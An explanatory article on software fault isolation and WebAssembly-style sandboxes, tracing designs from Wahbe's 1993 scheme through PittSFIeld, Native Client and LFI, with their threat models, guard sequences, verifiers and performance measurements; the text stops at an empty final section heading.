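# Software sandboxes for untrusted code, from Software Fault Isolation to WebAssembly

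## What a software sandbox has to stop

A software sandbox runs untrusted code, called the guest, in the same process as the trusted program that loads and runs it, called the host. It keeps the guest to its own part of that process's memory. A process is a running program together with the memory the operating system has given it. Operating systems normally rely on hardware to separate one process from another. A software sandbox instead separates the guest from the host within a single process by restricting or rewriting the guest's instructions. When the restrictions apply to machine instructions, the technique is called software fault isolation (SFI).

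Typical guests are plug-ins and libraries. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) had two programs in mind when they introduced SFI in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*. The database manager POSTGRES let users load their own C code for new data types such as polygons. In the desktop publishing program Quark XPress, bugs in third-party extensions corrupted internal data and made Quark itself look unreliable. More recently, Mozilla has sandboxed Firefox's font and XML parsing libraries, according to Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*.

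### Instructions, memory and system calls

A processor executes machine instructions, each a small operation such as adding two numbers. Instructions work on registers, a few dozen storage slots inside the processor. A load copies a value from memory into a register, and a store copies one from a register into memory. ARM64, the 64-bit Arm design, has 31 general-purpose registers, and all its instructions are four bytes long. On x86, the Intel and AMD design, instructions vary in length.

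A jump makes the processor continue at another address. If the instruction contains that address, anyone who inspects the code can see where the jump goes. A computed jump takes its target from a register or from memory, so the target can depend on anything the program did earlier, and inspecting the code may not reveal it. Loads and stores that take their address from a register have the same problem.

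The addresses in a program are virtual. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sets up a page table for each process, and the processor uses that table to translate each virtual address into a physical one. The table divides memory into pages, often of 4 KiB, and sets permissions for whether the program may read, write or execute each page. Accessing an unmapped address, which has no memory behind it, causes a fault that normally stops the program.

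Separate page tables keep one process from accessing another's data. A guest and a host in the same process share one page table, and the processor ordinarily applies the same permissions to a store by either of them. A software sandbox therefore has to keep the guest out of the host's data.

Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks privileged operations. To open a file or use the network, a program makes a system call by executing a special instruction (`syscall` on 64-bit x86, `svc` on ARM64). This instruction switches the processor to kernel mode and continues execution at an address the kernel set beforehand. An ordinary jump cannot replace it because a jump does not change the privilege level (University of San Francisco course notes, 2026).

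### The threat model

*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009), which describes Google's sandbox for x86 code in web browsers, assumes that the guest may contain arbitrary code and data. Once the host has accepted it, the guest may execute any reachable block of its instructions and call the host's services with invalid arguments. It may start threads and allocate memory up to set limits. It may also exploit race conditions, for instance by changing a value after the host checks it but before the host uses it.

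These assumptions are reasonable even for a library from a reputable developer, because an attacker who sends a malformed image to a buggy decoder may gain control of the decoder and make it behave like hostile code. As Bars and colleagues describe them, Google's rules for the heap sandbox in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, assume that the attacker can already read and write all the memory inside the sandbox, even while trusted code is using it in another thread.

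The remaining difference between the two cases is that an attacker who writes the guest can aim its code at flaws in the sandbox's own checks, while one who takes over a library has to start from the code that is there. A reader raised this issue in the discussion of a 2025 proposal by Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, to add a sandbox for native code to the widely used compiler LLVM. The reader asked whether LFI's checker had to withstand code written to defeat it or only to catch compiler mistakes. The developers had mentioned using it both to find compiler bugs and to let a cloud server check programs that its customers had compiled.

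Confinement alone does not stop a guest from running forever. The host needs another mechanism to do that, such as a timer that interrupts the guest, as Wahbe and colleagues suggested.

### Three ways out

An escape is any way by which a guest reads, writes or runs what lies outside its sandbox. Tan (2017), in *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, states the rules against it compactly. Give the guest a data region from address DB to DL, a code region from CB to CL, and a set SE of safe external addresses where trusted services begin. The three must not overlap. Then:

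- every address that the guest reads or writes must lie in [DB, DL];
- every jump must land in [CB, CL] or on an address in SE.

The most direct way for code to escape a sandbox is to read or write memory outside its region. A stray read can expose the host's passwords or keys, and a stray write can change the data that controls what the host does next. Comparing each address with both ends of the region before using it prevents this, but Tan calls that approach naive because it puts two checks in front of every memory access and slows the program badly. Much of the engineering in SFI goes into getting the same guarantee with less slowdown. Some sandboxes confine only writes, which protects the host's data from damage but not from being read.

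A sandbox must also restrict where the guest can jump. A guest that can jump to any address in the process can enter a host function just past the point where the function checks its arguments. Even a jump within the guest's own code can do harm, because the guest can skip the check before a store by jumping straight to the store.

A sandbox must also stop a guest from overwriting its own code or executing its data, because either could let it run instructions that nobody had inspected. Tan's rules prevent both by keeping writes out of the code region and jumps out of the data region. LFI instead keeps code and data in one region and relies on the page table, which makes code pages non-writable and data pages non-executable. According to *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024), the system has to set these permissions only once, when it starts the sandbox.

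The third way out is to call the operating system directly. The kernel grants files and other resources to a process as a whole, so a system call from the guest has the same access as one from the host. Wahbe and colleagues give the example of a guest that closes or deletes files the host still needs. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on SFI raises a less obvious case, in which the guest calls `read(fd, buf, size)` to copy data from a file to an address `buf` outside the guest's region. The kernel writes the data, so checks on the guest's own stores would not catch it.

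Sandboxes therefore forbid the system-call instruction and send each request through the runtime, the trusted code that loads the guest and answers its requests. Native Client's runtime provides no calls for opening network connections and gives the guest no access to the names of local files. LFI's compiler turns each system call into a call to the runtime, which can refuse it. The protection depends on what the runtime allows, and one participant in the LLVM discussion argued that any sandbox is mostly fake if it doesn't restrict the system-call interface.

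### Why not a separate process or a safer language

The usual way to isolate untrusted code is to run it in its own process, and for many programs that is enough. The code runs at native speed without being recompiled. But this is slow when the host program and the untrusted code call each other often. Each call has to enter the kernel, copy arguments, save and restore registers, and switch page tables, and the return repeats much of this work. According to Yedidia, a switch between two Linux processes takes thousands of processor cycles. Android keeps its media codecs in a separate process, and Yedidia and colleagues estimate that the communication adds roughly 50% overhead to audio encoding.

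Processes also take time to start and destroy, which matters to cloud services that run thousands of short-lived programs. Each one uses more memory. Moving an existing library into a separate process can force developers to restructure the application around it.

Rewriting the library in a memory-safe language, one that rules out stray memory accesses, takes a lot of work. In 2017, Tan called the effort of rewriting old C and C++ code significant, and LFI's developers still gave that effort as a reason for sandboxing in 2025. Some media codecs also include tens or even hundreds of thousands of lines of handwritten assembly, the textual form of machine instructions. A safe language would not solve every problem. Many bugs in V8 begin as logic errors in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and Bars and colleagues point out that writing this compiler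 in a safe language such as Rust would not stop it from producing faulty code.

Tan compares the main options as follows. "Language-based isolation" here means systems such as the Java Virtual Machine.

| Mechanism | Cost of switching | Slowdown of ordinary instructions | Special compiler | Engineering effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | very high | none | no | none |
| Processes | high | none | no | none |
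| Language-based isolation | low | medium with run-time checks, none with purely static ones | yes | high |
| SFI | low | low | maybe | none or medium |

Developers can combine these mechanisms. Yee and colleagues put an "outer" sandbox at the process boundary to filter system calls, in case the inner one failed. They also argued that the inner sandbox protects the operating system, whose process barrier might have defects.

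### What each kind of sandbox has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for the sandbox to be secure. Its size and contents differ between the two main families of software sandbox.

In the first family, the guest arrives as machine code. A compiler or rewriting tool has already inserted guards, which are instructions that force an address into the permitted region before the guest uses it. Before the guest runs, a verifier checks the machine code and rejects it if it breaks the sandbox's rules. This design requires trusting the verifier, the runtime, the host functions that the guest may call, the kernel and the processor, but not the compiler, because the verifier should reject any unsafe code the compiler produces.

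Verifiers can be small. Native Client's has fewer than 600 C statements, including its x86 decoder, and LFI's developers put theirs at around 400 lines, excluding the decoder. By comparison, Yedidia counted more than 2 million lines in LLVM, with hundreds of known bugs that make it produce wrong code. However, a guest checked this way runs on only one type of processor, and its developers must build it with suitable tools.

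In the second family, the guest is delivered in a portable language that cannot express an access outside the sandbox. The main example is WebAssembly, which Haas, Rossberg and colleagues designed for web browsers and described in *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (2017). Its ordinary memory is a single array of bytes, called linear memory, and a program refers to positions in this array instead of machine addresses. A type check called Wasm validation rejects malformed programs, and a compiler then translates the rest into machine code.

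Here the compiler is part of the trusted computing base. Haas and colleagues proved that WebAssembly's type system is sound, but the proof covers the language, and a compiler bug can still turn a valid program into unsafe machine code. A smaller compiler reduces this risk but sacrifices some speed. Cranelift, built with WebAssembly in mind, had about 200,000 lines by Yedidia's count and generated significantly slower code than LLVM. The families overlap, since researchers have also built tools, such as VeriWasm, that check a WebAssembly compiler's output.

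V8's heap sandbox fits neither family well. It removes raw memory addresses from the data an attacker might corrupt, so corrupted data cannot point outside the sandbox. All the engine code that reads this data remains trusted, and Bars and colleagues call the resulting attack surface vast.

### Isolation and memory safety

Isolation keeps a guest's accesses within its region. Memory safety is stricter because it also requires that each access stay within the object it was meant for and that the object still exist. A C program with a buffer overflow, a write past the end of an array, still has the overflow when it runs in a sandbox. LFI's developers confirmed this when a reader asked. Haas and colleagues wrote that a faulty WebAssembly program can at worst "make a mess of the data in its own memory".

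Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020), in *Everything Old is New Again*, showed that such damage can be serious. They separate host security, which protects the host from a malicious guest, from binary security, which protects a benign guest from attackers who exploit its bugs. They found WebAssembly's binary security weaker than that of native code in several respects. Native programs can leave unmapped pages between areas of memory and mark constants as read-only. WebAssembly's linear memory has no gaps and is all writable, so an overflow can run undetected from one area into the next and overwrite even text that is supposed to be constant. *WADE* (2026) lists the same weaknesses.

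WebAssembly does protect a guest's return addresses, which determine where execution continues when a function finishes. It keeps them outside linear memory, where an overflow cannot reach them. WebAssembly's developers conclude on its *Security* page that programs do not need the usual defences against overwritten return addresses and injected code. Lehmann and colleagues reply that this overlooks attacks on data. Suppose a guest passes a fixed piece of text to the browser's `eval` function, which runs text as JavaScript. An attacker who overwrites that text can run a script in the web page without breaking the sandbox, because the host has permitted the call. The damage a corrupted guest can do therefore depends on the data it holds and the functions the host lets it call.

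### From 1993 to 2026

Wahbe and colleagues published the first SFI scheme in 1993, for the MIPS and Alpha processors. McCamant and Morrisett's *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* brought the technique to x86 in 2006 with PittSFIeld, and Google released Native Client in December 2008. WebAssembly was announced in 2015 and reached all the major browsers in 2017. Yedidia presented LFI for ARM64 in 2024. By 2025, according to Bars and colleagues, V8's heap sandbox was arguably the most widely deployed SFI system. In April 2026, LFI's developers were adding x86-64 support to LLVM. LLVM's current documentation lists both ARM64 and x86-64, but the x86-64 version still doesn't rewrite ordinary memory accesses.

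## Forcing memory accesses into a region with the 1993 scheme

Wahbe and colleagues designed their scheme for processors such as MIPS and Alpha, whose instructions all have the same length. The basic form confines a guest's writes and jumps but not its reads.

### Segments and unsafe instructions

The scheme divides the process's addresses into segments whose size is a power of two, and each segment starts at a multiple of its size. All addresses in a segment therefore share the same upper bits, called the segment identifier, and no other segment has them. In hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, a 16 MiB segment starting at 0x0A000000 ends at 0x0AFFFFFF. Every address in it begins with 0A, so a program can test those two digits instead of comparing an address with both ends of the segment. According to Tan, all later SFI systems adopted this idea.

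Each guest gets one segment for its code and another for its static data, heap and stack, so its writes can't reach its code. If an address has the right segment identifier but is unmapped, the usual page fault stops the guest.

Most instructions need no change. Wahbe and colleagues call a store or jump unsafe when a tool cannot check its target address before the program runs. Most unsafe instructions take that address from a register, as does the jump that returns from a function.

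### Checking an address or forcing it

Wahbe and colleagues describe two ways to handle an unsafe instruction. Segment matching inserts four instructions before it:

1. Copy the target address into a reserved register, which only inserted code may change.
2. Shift the address to the right until only the segment identifier is left.
3. Compare the result with the correct identifier.
4. Trap if they differ.

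The trap shows which instruction went wrong, which helps developers find bugs.

Address sandboxing inserts only two instructions and doesn't check anything. A bitwise AND clears the upper bits of the address, and a bitwise OR replaces them with the guest's segment identifier. Suppose a guest whose data segment starts at 0x0A000000 tries to write to 0x2F001234:

```
0x2F001234 AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x00001234
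0x00001234 OR  0x0A000000 = 0x0A001234
```

The write goes to 0x0A001234, in the guest's own data. If the guest had asked for 0x0A001234, the two instructions would have left it unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before. A faulty program gets no warning and may damage its own data. McCamant and Morrisett defend this choice by arguing that a security mechanism should favour legitimate code, which rarely uses a bad address. In their tests of PittSFIeld on x86, checking addresses added 12% more overhead on average than forcing them.

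Forcing addresses also makes it easier to share memory. The host can map the same physical memory into several guests' segments, at the same offset in each. If one guest receives a pointer to another guest's mapping and writes through it, the guard replaces the upper bits with those of the first guest's own segment, so the write still reaches the shared memory. This technique, which Wahbe and colleagues call lazy pointer swizzling, adds no instructions.

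### Why the guard needs its own register

A guard is useless if the guest can jump past it. Suppose the inserted instructions used an ordinary register, `r1`:

```
r1 = r1 AND 0x00FFFFFF
r1 = r1 OR  0x0A000000
store value at address r1
```

A hostile guest could put 0x2F001234 in `r1` and jump straight to the second line. The jump stays within the guest's code segment, so the scheme permits it. The OR has no effect, because 2F already contains every bit set in 0A. The store then writes to 0x2F001234, outside the guest's segment.

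The 1993 scheme uses a reserved register instead:

```
reserved = r1 AND 0x00FFFFFF
reserved = reserved OR 0x0A000000
store value at address reserved
```

The guest can still put a bad address in `r1` and jump to the second line, but neither of the remaining instructions uses `r1`. The reserved register still holds the address left by an earlier guard, such as 0x0A000500. The OR leaves that address unchanged, and the store writes to the guest's own data. Jumping directly to the store has the same result. Trusted code gives the reserved registers valid values each time it enters the guest, so these jumps are safe even before the first guard runs. McCamant and Morrisett call this argument the 1993 paper's key contribution.

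Stores and jumps need separate reserved registers, because an address that is safe to jump to is not safe to write to. The mask and the two segment identifiers take three more, making five. MIPS and Alpha have at least 32 registers. When Wahbe and colleagues kept the compiler from using five of them on MIPS, programs took only 0.4% longer on average. The x86 processors of the time had fewer registers to spare, and their variable-length instructions also complicated jumps.

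The prototype used a modified version of the gcc compiler to insert the guards, and a verifier for MIPS code checked the result. A computed jump can land on any instruction and skip the ones before it. The verifier therefore looks for each instruction that changes a reserved register and follows the instructions that are certain to run next. If it reaches a store through that register or a possible jump before the register holds a valid address again, it rejects the code.

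Wahbe and colleagues also wanted to add guards to programs that were already compiled, but found that no practical tool could yet do this reliably. Such a tool would have to tell code from data and free some registers the program was already using.

### Guard zones and the stack pointer

Many stores add a small constant to the address in a register, for example to reach a field 12 bytes into a record. Forcing the final address into the segment would take three instructions, one for the addition and two for the guard. Wahbe and colleagues save an instruction by guarding only the register and leaving the addition to the store.

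Adding a store's constant offset to the guarded register can produce an address just outside the segment. If the register holds 0x0AFFFFFC after the guard, adding 12 gives 0x0B000008. The scheme therefore leaves the pages on both sides of each segment unmapped, so that such a store faults. Wahbe and colleagues call these pages guard zones, and the guard pages in later sandboxes derive from them. Each zone must be at least as wide as the largest offset a store can contain, which the paper gives as 64K in either direction on MIPS.

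Guard zones also reduce the overhead of protecting the stack pointer, the register that marks the current end of the stack. Functions use it constantly to reach their local variables but change it less often, so the scheme treats it as a reserved register and guards it only when it changes. A change by a small constant needs no guard if the program uses the new value in a load or store before the next jump, because that load or store causes a fault if the pointer has moved into a guard zone.

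McCamant and Morrisett show why the access has to come before the next jump. Two later SFI tools, MiSFIT and SASI, relied on the compiler to keep the stack pointer in the data region. A guest could defeat them by calling `alloca(16)`, which reserves 16 bytes on the stack, in a loop. Each call moved the pointer a little without reading or writing memory there, so the pointer could cross a guard zone without a fault. Once the pointer was close to the target, the guest called a function whose arguments went onto the stack and overwrote the target.

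Wahbe and colleagues suggested moving guards out of loops but did not implement it. Tan describes how Zeng and colleagues did so in 2011, using guard zones. In a loop that reads an array of four-byte numbers, a single guard before the loop puts the first address inside the region. If a read succeeds, its address was in the region, because a read in a guard zone would fault. The next address is only four bytes further on, so it is either in the region or in the guard zone.

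### Measurements from 1993

Wahbe and colleagues tested the scheme on a 40 MHz DECstation 5000/240, which has a MIPS processor, and a 160 MHz DEC Alpha 400. They sandboxed all the code of 16 C programs, including the C programs in the SPEC92 benchmark suite. Two would not compile on the Alpha. Confining only writes and jumps slowed the programs by an average of 4.3% on both machines. The largest slowdown was 13.3%, for the program espresso on the Alpha.

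Some programs ran faster with the guards. "Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation" suggests that the guards may have changed how the code fitted into the processor's instruction cache. The MIPS programs executed 10.5% more instructions on average, but some of the extra instructions ran while the processor would otherwise have been waiting for floating-point results. Programs that did a lot of floating-point arithmetic slowed by 2.5%, and the others by 5.6%.

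Confining reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on MIPS and 17.6% on Alpha. These figures are too low, because reads in library code remained unconfined. Confining reads slows programs more than confining writes, mainly because programs read memory more often than they write to it. Tan cites measurements on x86 in which about half of all executed instructions accessed memory, while only about a tenth wrote to it. The well-known figure of 4% applies to a sandbox that does not confine reads, so its guest can read all of the host's memory.

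Calls between guest and host were much faster than communication between processes, which Wahbe and colleagues measured by timing a one-byte round trip through a pipe, an operating-system channel. All times are in microseconds.

| Operation | DECstation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Call across the sandbox boundary, saving no registers | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| The same, saving integer registers | 1.81 | 1.35 |
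| The same, saving integer and floating-point registers | 2.83 | 1.80 |
| Round trip between processes through a pipe | 204.72 | 227.88 |

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* also reports tests of POSTGRES on the DECstation with Sequoia 2000, a benchmark based on climate scientists' database queries. Four of its eleven queries use user-defined polygon types. Only the code for these types was sandboxed, since POSTGRES itself was trusted. The paper estimates the overhead of a version with separate processes, which was not built, by multiplying the number of calls by the time for a pipe round trip.

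| Query | Calls across the boundary | Measured SFI overhead | Estimated overhead with separate processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60,989 | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| 7 | 121,986 | 1.8% | 38.6% |
| 8 | 121,978 | 2.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 1,427,024 | 5.7% | 31.9% |

### When faster calls are worth slower code

Wahbe and colleagues acknowledged that their approach may seem backwards, because it slows down ordinary execution to speed up less frequent calls. They expressed the trade as a formula:

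saving = (1 − *r*) × *t*c − *h* × *t*d

Here *t*c is the share of running time spent on crossings (calls between protected parts of the program) when hardware separates those parts, and *t*d is the share spent in guest code. The guards slow guest code by a fraction *h*, and *r* is the time for a software crossing divided by the time for a hardware crossing. SFI is faster when the result is positive.

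Suppose a program spends 10% of its time on crossings and the rest in guest code. With *h* at 4.3%, the guards add 3.9% to the running time, so SFI must cut crossing time by at least 39% to break even. On the DECstation, SFI would beat any hardware mechanism that took more than 1.8 microseconds per crossing. Wahbe and his colleagues knew of no hardware mechanism faster than that.

If the same program spent only 3% of its time on crossings, SFI would make it slower even if SFI's own crossings took no time. A guest that runs a long calculation and rarely calls its host is therefore a poor candidate for SFI. When reads are confined too, the slowdown measured on MIPS is 21.8%, and crossings would have to take up about 18% of the time before SFI could make the program faster.

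The POSTGRES result also depends heavily on the comparison with pipes. By the paper's figures, a process-based mechanism would have matched SFI if each crossing took between about 10 and 37 microseconds, depending on the query. The paper cites Spring, a research operating system whose calls between address spaces took 73 times as long as a local function call. At that ratio, a crossing on the DECstation would have taken about 7 microseconds, and separate processes would have been faster than SFI on all four queries. This comparison is rough because Spring ran on a different processor.

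On today's mainstream systems, calling into a sandbox is still much faster than switching between processes. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025) measured 23 nanoseconds for a sandbox call on a Pixel 7 phone and 6,807 nanoseconds for a process switch. Their guards slowed ARM64 code in the SPEC 2017 benchmarks by 6.9% when they confined both reads and writes, and by 1.6% when they confined writes but not reads.

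Other systems switch much faster. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives 400 to 600 processor cycles for a context switch in seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *NanoZone* (2025) describes a hardware-based way to separate parts of one Arm process, and its fastest switch takes about 74 cycles. Yedidia and Garfinkel also measured 74 cycles for an LFI call, although on different hardware. At such similar speeds, software guards would save almost no time per switch. But NanoZone's full set of protections slowed the C programs in SPEC CPU2017 by 7.13% on average.

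### Omniware

Two of the scheme's inventors, Lucco and Wahbe, later used it for mobile code, programs that a computer downloads and runs. Their company, Colusa Software, released Omniware in August 1995, according to *Full circle at Microsoft*, a blog post about the origins of .NET. Omniware was probably the first mobile-code system built on SFI. In *Omniware*, Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe compare the system with Java, Safe-Tcl and others that tied developers to a particular language.

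Omniware compiled ordinary C and C++ into code for an imaginary processor, OmniVM, so that one module could run on different machines. When a browser loaded the module, Omniware translated it into the real processor's instructions and added the SFI checks. The host could set read and write permissions separately for each segment.

Lucco and colleagues reported that, on a SPARCstation 5, eight C programs ran an average of 5.8% slower than native versions. That figure includes the slowdown from making the code portable as well as from the checks. However, the running times they list do not match the stated overheads for four of the programs, and give an average of 8.8%. For the gcc compiler, they state an overhead of 9.1%, but the listed times differ by 24%.

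Microsoft (1996) announced on March 12 that it had acquired Colusa and would use its technology in future Internet and development tools. McCamant and Morrisett later found little public information about how Omniware's safety checks worked, especially on x86.

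## Confining jumps on x86 with PittSFIeld and Native Client

The 1993 scheme lets a guest jump to any instruction in its own code segment. This is safe on MIPS and Alpha, where every instruction starts at an address that is a multiple of four, but an x86 instruction is 1 to 15 bytes long and can start at any address. If a guest jumps into the middle of one, the processor decodes the bytes from that point as different instructions, which the verifier has not checked.

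### Instructions hidden inside other instructions

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a short example:

```
25 CD 80 00 00
```

The x86 bytes `25 CD 80 00 00` encode a harmless instruction, an AND of the register `eax` with the constant 0x000080CD. If the processor starts at the second byte, it reads `CD 80`, which is `int 0x80`, a Linux system call. A guest whose code contains this AND could jump to its second byte and call the kernel directly.

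A verifier that searched for forbidden instructions at every byte would reject many harmless programs whose constants happen to contain the same values. Hidden instructions are also hard to remove. McCamant and Morrisett point out that these instructions depend on the exact encoding of the intended ones, including the final addresses of jump targets, and that most changes to the hidden instructions would garble the real code.

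Some earlier x86 tools kept a list of permitted targets instead. MiSFIT stored them in a hash table and inserted code to look up the target of each computed jump. It also kept return addresses on a separate, protected stack.

### PittSFIeld

PittSFIeld gives x86 code an alignment that the processor itself does not require. It divides the code into bundles of 16 bytes, which McCamant and Morrisett call chunks, and pads them with no-ops, instructions that do nothing. The rewritten code follows these rules:

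- No instruction crosses a bundle boundary, so an instruction starts at every multiple of 16.
- Every jump target is at the start of a bundle.
- Every function call is at the end of a bundle, so that the function returns to the start of the next one.
- A guard is always in the same bundle as the instruction it protects.

Before each computed jump, a guard clears the lowest four bits of the target address. The jump can then land only at the start of a bundle, so the guest cannot reach hidden instructions or skip a guard, which sits in the same bundle as the instruction it protects and comes before it. PittSFIeld therefore does not need registers that always hold a safe address, as the 1993 scheme did. This helps on 32-bit x86, which has only eight general-purpose registers.

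PittSFIeld also needs only one instruction to force an address into a region, where the 1993 scheme needs two. Its code region starts at 0x10000000 and its data region at 0x20000000, each 16 MiB long. Only one of the upper eight bits is set in each case, so an AND is enough:

```
0x2F001234 AND 0x20FFFFFF = 0x20001234
```

If the original address lacks that bit, the result falls in the first 16 MiB of memory, which the system leaves unused. For jumps, the mask is 0x10FFFFF0, which also clears the lowest four bits.

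The x86 return instruction, `ret`, takes its target from the stack, and the processor predicts that target from its record of recent calls. PittSFIeld benefits from this prediction by masking the return address on the stack and then executing an ordinary `ret`. When McCamant and Morrisett replaced this with a masked jump through a register, the average overhead rose from 21% to 27%. Masking the address on the stack is safe only if the guest has a single thread and nothing else writes to its memory. Otherwise, another thread could replace the address after it has been masked.

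The 21% comes from the 12 programs of SPECint2000, a benchmark suite, on a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4, with writes and jumps confined but not reads. Confining only jumps slowed the programs by 13%. The rewritten programs were 1.62 to 1.96 times as large as the originals, but compression removed most of the difference because the added instructions are very repetitive.

The guards took hardly any longer to run than no-ops of the same length. Most of the slowdown came from the extra instructions, which take time to execute and displace useful code from the processor's instruction cache. Padding slowed large programs more than small ones.

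McCamant and Morrisett produced a machine-checked proof for a simplified model of PittSFIeld's verifier. They also tested PittSFIeld on six decompression programs, which ran 28% slower than native code on average. VX32, a sandbox that uses x86 hardware to confine memory accesses, slowed the same programs by 3%. When PittSFIeld confined only jumps, the slowdown was 15%, and McCamant and Morrisett used this figure to estimate the performance of a sandbox that combined PittSFIeld's jump confinement with hardware memory protection, as Native Client does.

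### Native Client's rules

Native Client uses segmentation, a feature of 32-bit x86 processors. A segment is a range of memory with a starting address and a limit. The processor adds the starting address to every address the program uses and causes a fault if the access goes past the limit. Native Client's runtime gives the guest a data segment that covers its sandbox region, at first 256 MB and later 1 GB, and a code segment that ends where the guest's code ends. The hardware then confines both reads and writes without any inserted instructions.

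Yee and colleagues list seven constraints on the guest's program:

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | The operating system keeps the code read-only once the runtime has loaded it. |
| C2 | The program is statically linked for a start address of zero, and its code begins at 64K. |
| C3 | Every computed jump or call uses a masking sequence called `nacljmp`. |
| C4 | At least one `hlt` instruction, which stops the guest, pads the code to the end of its last page. |
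| C5 | No instruction or `nacljmp` crosses a 32-byte boundary. |
| C6 | Decoding one instruction after another from the start reaches every valid instruction. |
| C7 | Every direct jump, one whose target is written in the instruction, goes to a valid instruction. |

C1 and C6 together make disassembly reliable, so the verifier can find every instruction that the guest will execute. C1 also depends on memory keeping the values the runtime wrote there. The rowhammer attack later undermined this assumption by flipping bits in memory chips.

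Native Client's bundles are 32 bytes long, so a `nacljmp` clears the lowest five bits of an address:

```
eax = eax AND 0xFFFFFFE0
jump to address eax
```

Suppose the guest tries to jump to 0x00010047. Its code begins at 64K, or 0x00010000, so this address is seven bytes into the third bundle. The mask moves the jump back to the start of that bundle:

```
0x00010047 AND 0xFFFFFFE0 = 0x00010040
```

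The mask doesn't change the upper bits of the address. If the address is beyond the end of the guest's code, the code segment causes a fault, so the sequence needs only five bytes instead of the 14 that Yee and colleagues give for typical designs without segments. *How to write assembler for x86 NaCl platform*, part of Chromium's documentation, shows the bytes as `83 E0 E0 FF E0`. The last two bytes are an unmasked jump on their own, so the verifier has to treat the mask and the jump as a unit that nothing may enter halfway.

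### Banned instructions

Native Client forbids `syscall` and `int`, which call the operating system, and all instructions that change the segment registers. A guest that could load its own segment values would no longer be confined. Native Client also forbids privileged instructions, except `hlt`. The verifier allows only known useful prefixes, which are extra bytes that modify an x86 instruction. An earlier version allowed more prefixes, and during testing some programs hung the processor until someone power-cycled the machine.

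Native Client also bans `ret`, even though almost every function ends with one. Guests can run several threads, so another thread could change a return address on the stack after it is masked but before `ret` uses it. PittSFIeld avoids this problem by allowing only one thread. A Native Client guest instead copies the return address into a register, which other threads cannot change, and jumps to it with a `nacljmp`. For the same reason, Native Client forbids jumps and calls that read their target directly from memory.

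### How the verifier works

Native Client's verifier, which Yee and colleagues call a validator, makes two passes. The first starts at the beginning of the code and does the following for each instruction:

1. Reject the program if the instruction is forbidden.
2. Add the instruction's address to a list, S.
3. Reject the program if the instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary.
4. If it is a computed jump or call, reject the program unless the correct mask comes immediately before it in the same bundle. For any other instruction, add its address to a second list of permitted jump targets.
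5. Move forward by the length of the instruction.

The second pass checks the target of every direct jump and call against the list of permitted addresses. The list excludes the computed jump that forms the second half of each `nacljmp`, so a direct jump cannot go there and skip the mask.

Yee and colleagues prove that a guest executing an instruction in S can only reach other instructions in S. Suppose, to the contrary, that an instruction A in S leads to an address outside S. The code segment ensures that this address is still within the guest's code, which leaves three possibilities:

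- The processor continues from A to the next instruction. Its address is A's address plus A's length, and the first pass added that address to S.
- A is a direct jump or call. The second pass found its target in the list of permitted targets, all of which are in S.
- A is a computed jump or call. The mask has just run, so the target is a multiple of 32. No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary, so an instruction starts at every such address in the code, and the first pass added it to S.

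Each case contradicts the assumption. A guest that starts in S therefore stays in S, where the verifier has checked every instruction.

The argument does not cover hardware exceptions, such as those caused by an invalid memory access, because the operating system controls where execution continues after them. Native Client does not let guests handle these exceptions. Its changes to the stack segment make the guest's stack appear invalid to Linux and Windows, which then terminate the process.

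The proof also covers only the algorithm, so the C program that implements it can still have bugs. Yee and colleagues tested their program with random instructions, every valid x86 instruction and randomly altered programs. These tests exposed critical defects, and contestants in a public contest Google held in 2009 found more bugs in Native Client. Other researchers later wrote RockSalt, a verifier that checks the same kind of rules and has a machine-checked proof. Native Client's own verifier checked about 30 MB of code per second on a 2.4 GHz laptop, which was fast enough not to delay users.

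### The inner and outer sandboxes

The segments, bundles and verifier form what Yee and colleagues call the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox, which filters system calls, works much like the earlier tools systrace and Janus. Native Client also runs each guest, together with the runtime, in its own process separate from the browser, so an exception in one guest does not stop anything else.

Calls between the browser and a guest therefore still cross a process boundary. Wahbe and colleagues had introduced SFI largely to avoid such crossings, whereas Native Client used it mainly for security and portability. Its developers considered controlling system calls in the kernel, as Microsoft Research's Xax did, but rejected this as impractical, partly because Xax required a Windows driver that would need updating for every supported build. They also noted that Windows may load shared libraries into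 every process, including one meant to contain only untrusted code. The inner sandbox keeps the guest away from those libraries, which a barrier around the whole process cannot do.

### Speed and size on 32-bit x86

Yee and colleagues compiled the SPEC2000 benchmarks under Native Client's rules and ran them as ordinary Linux programs, without the outer sandbox. The average slowdown was less than 5%, and individual results ranged from a 1.2% speed-up for vpr to a 13% slowdown for perlbmk. Code size grew by 2% to 58%, mostly because of alignment. The worst slowdowns again came from the instruction cache. In the chess program crafty, the processor's instruction-fetch unit was stalled for 83% of cycles, compared with 49% in the ordinary version.

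Larger applications fared well. The game Quake ran at 143.7 frames per second under Native Client and 143.3 without it. A video decoder of about 11,000 lines needed about 20 more lines of C to run under Native Client, more than half of them for error checking.

Native Client's 5% overhead is much lower than PittSFIeld's 13% for confining jumps, though the two teams used different processors and compilers. Google's engineers later suggested that PittSFIeld had used poorly chosen instructions and more alignment than it needed. Emamdoost and McCamant found in *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (2018) that padding could be reduced further by letting guests execute some overlapping instructions, as long as those are safe too.

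### Replacing segments on ARM and x86-64

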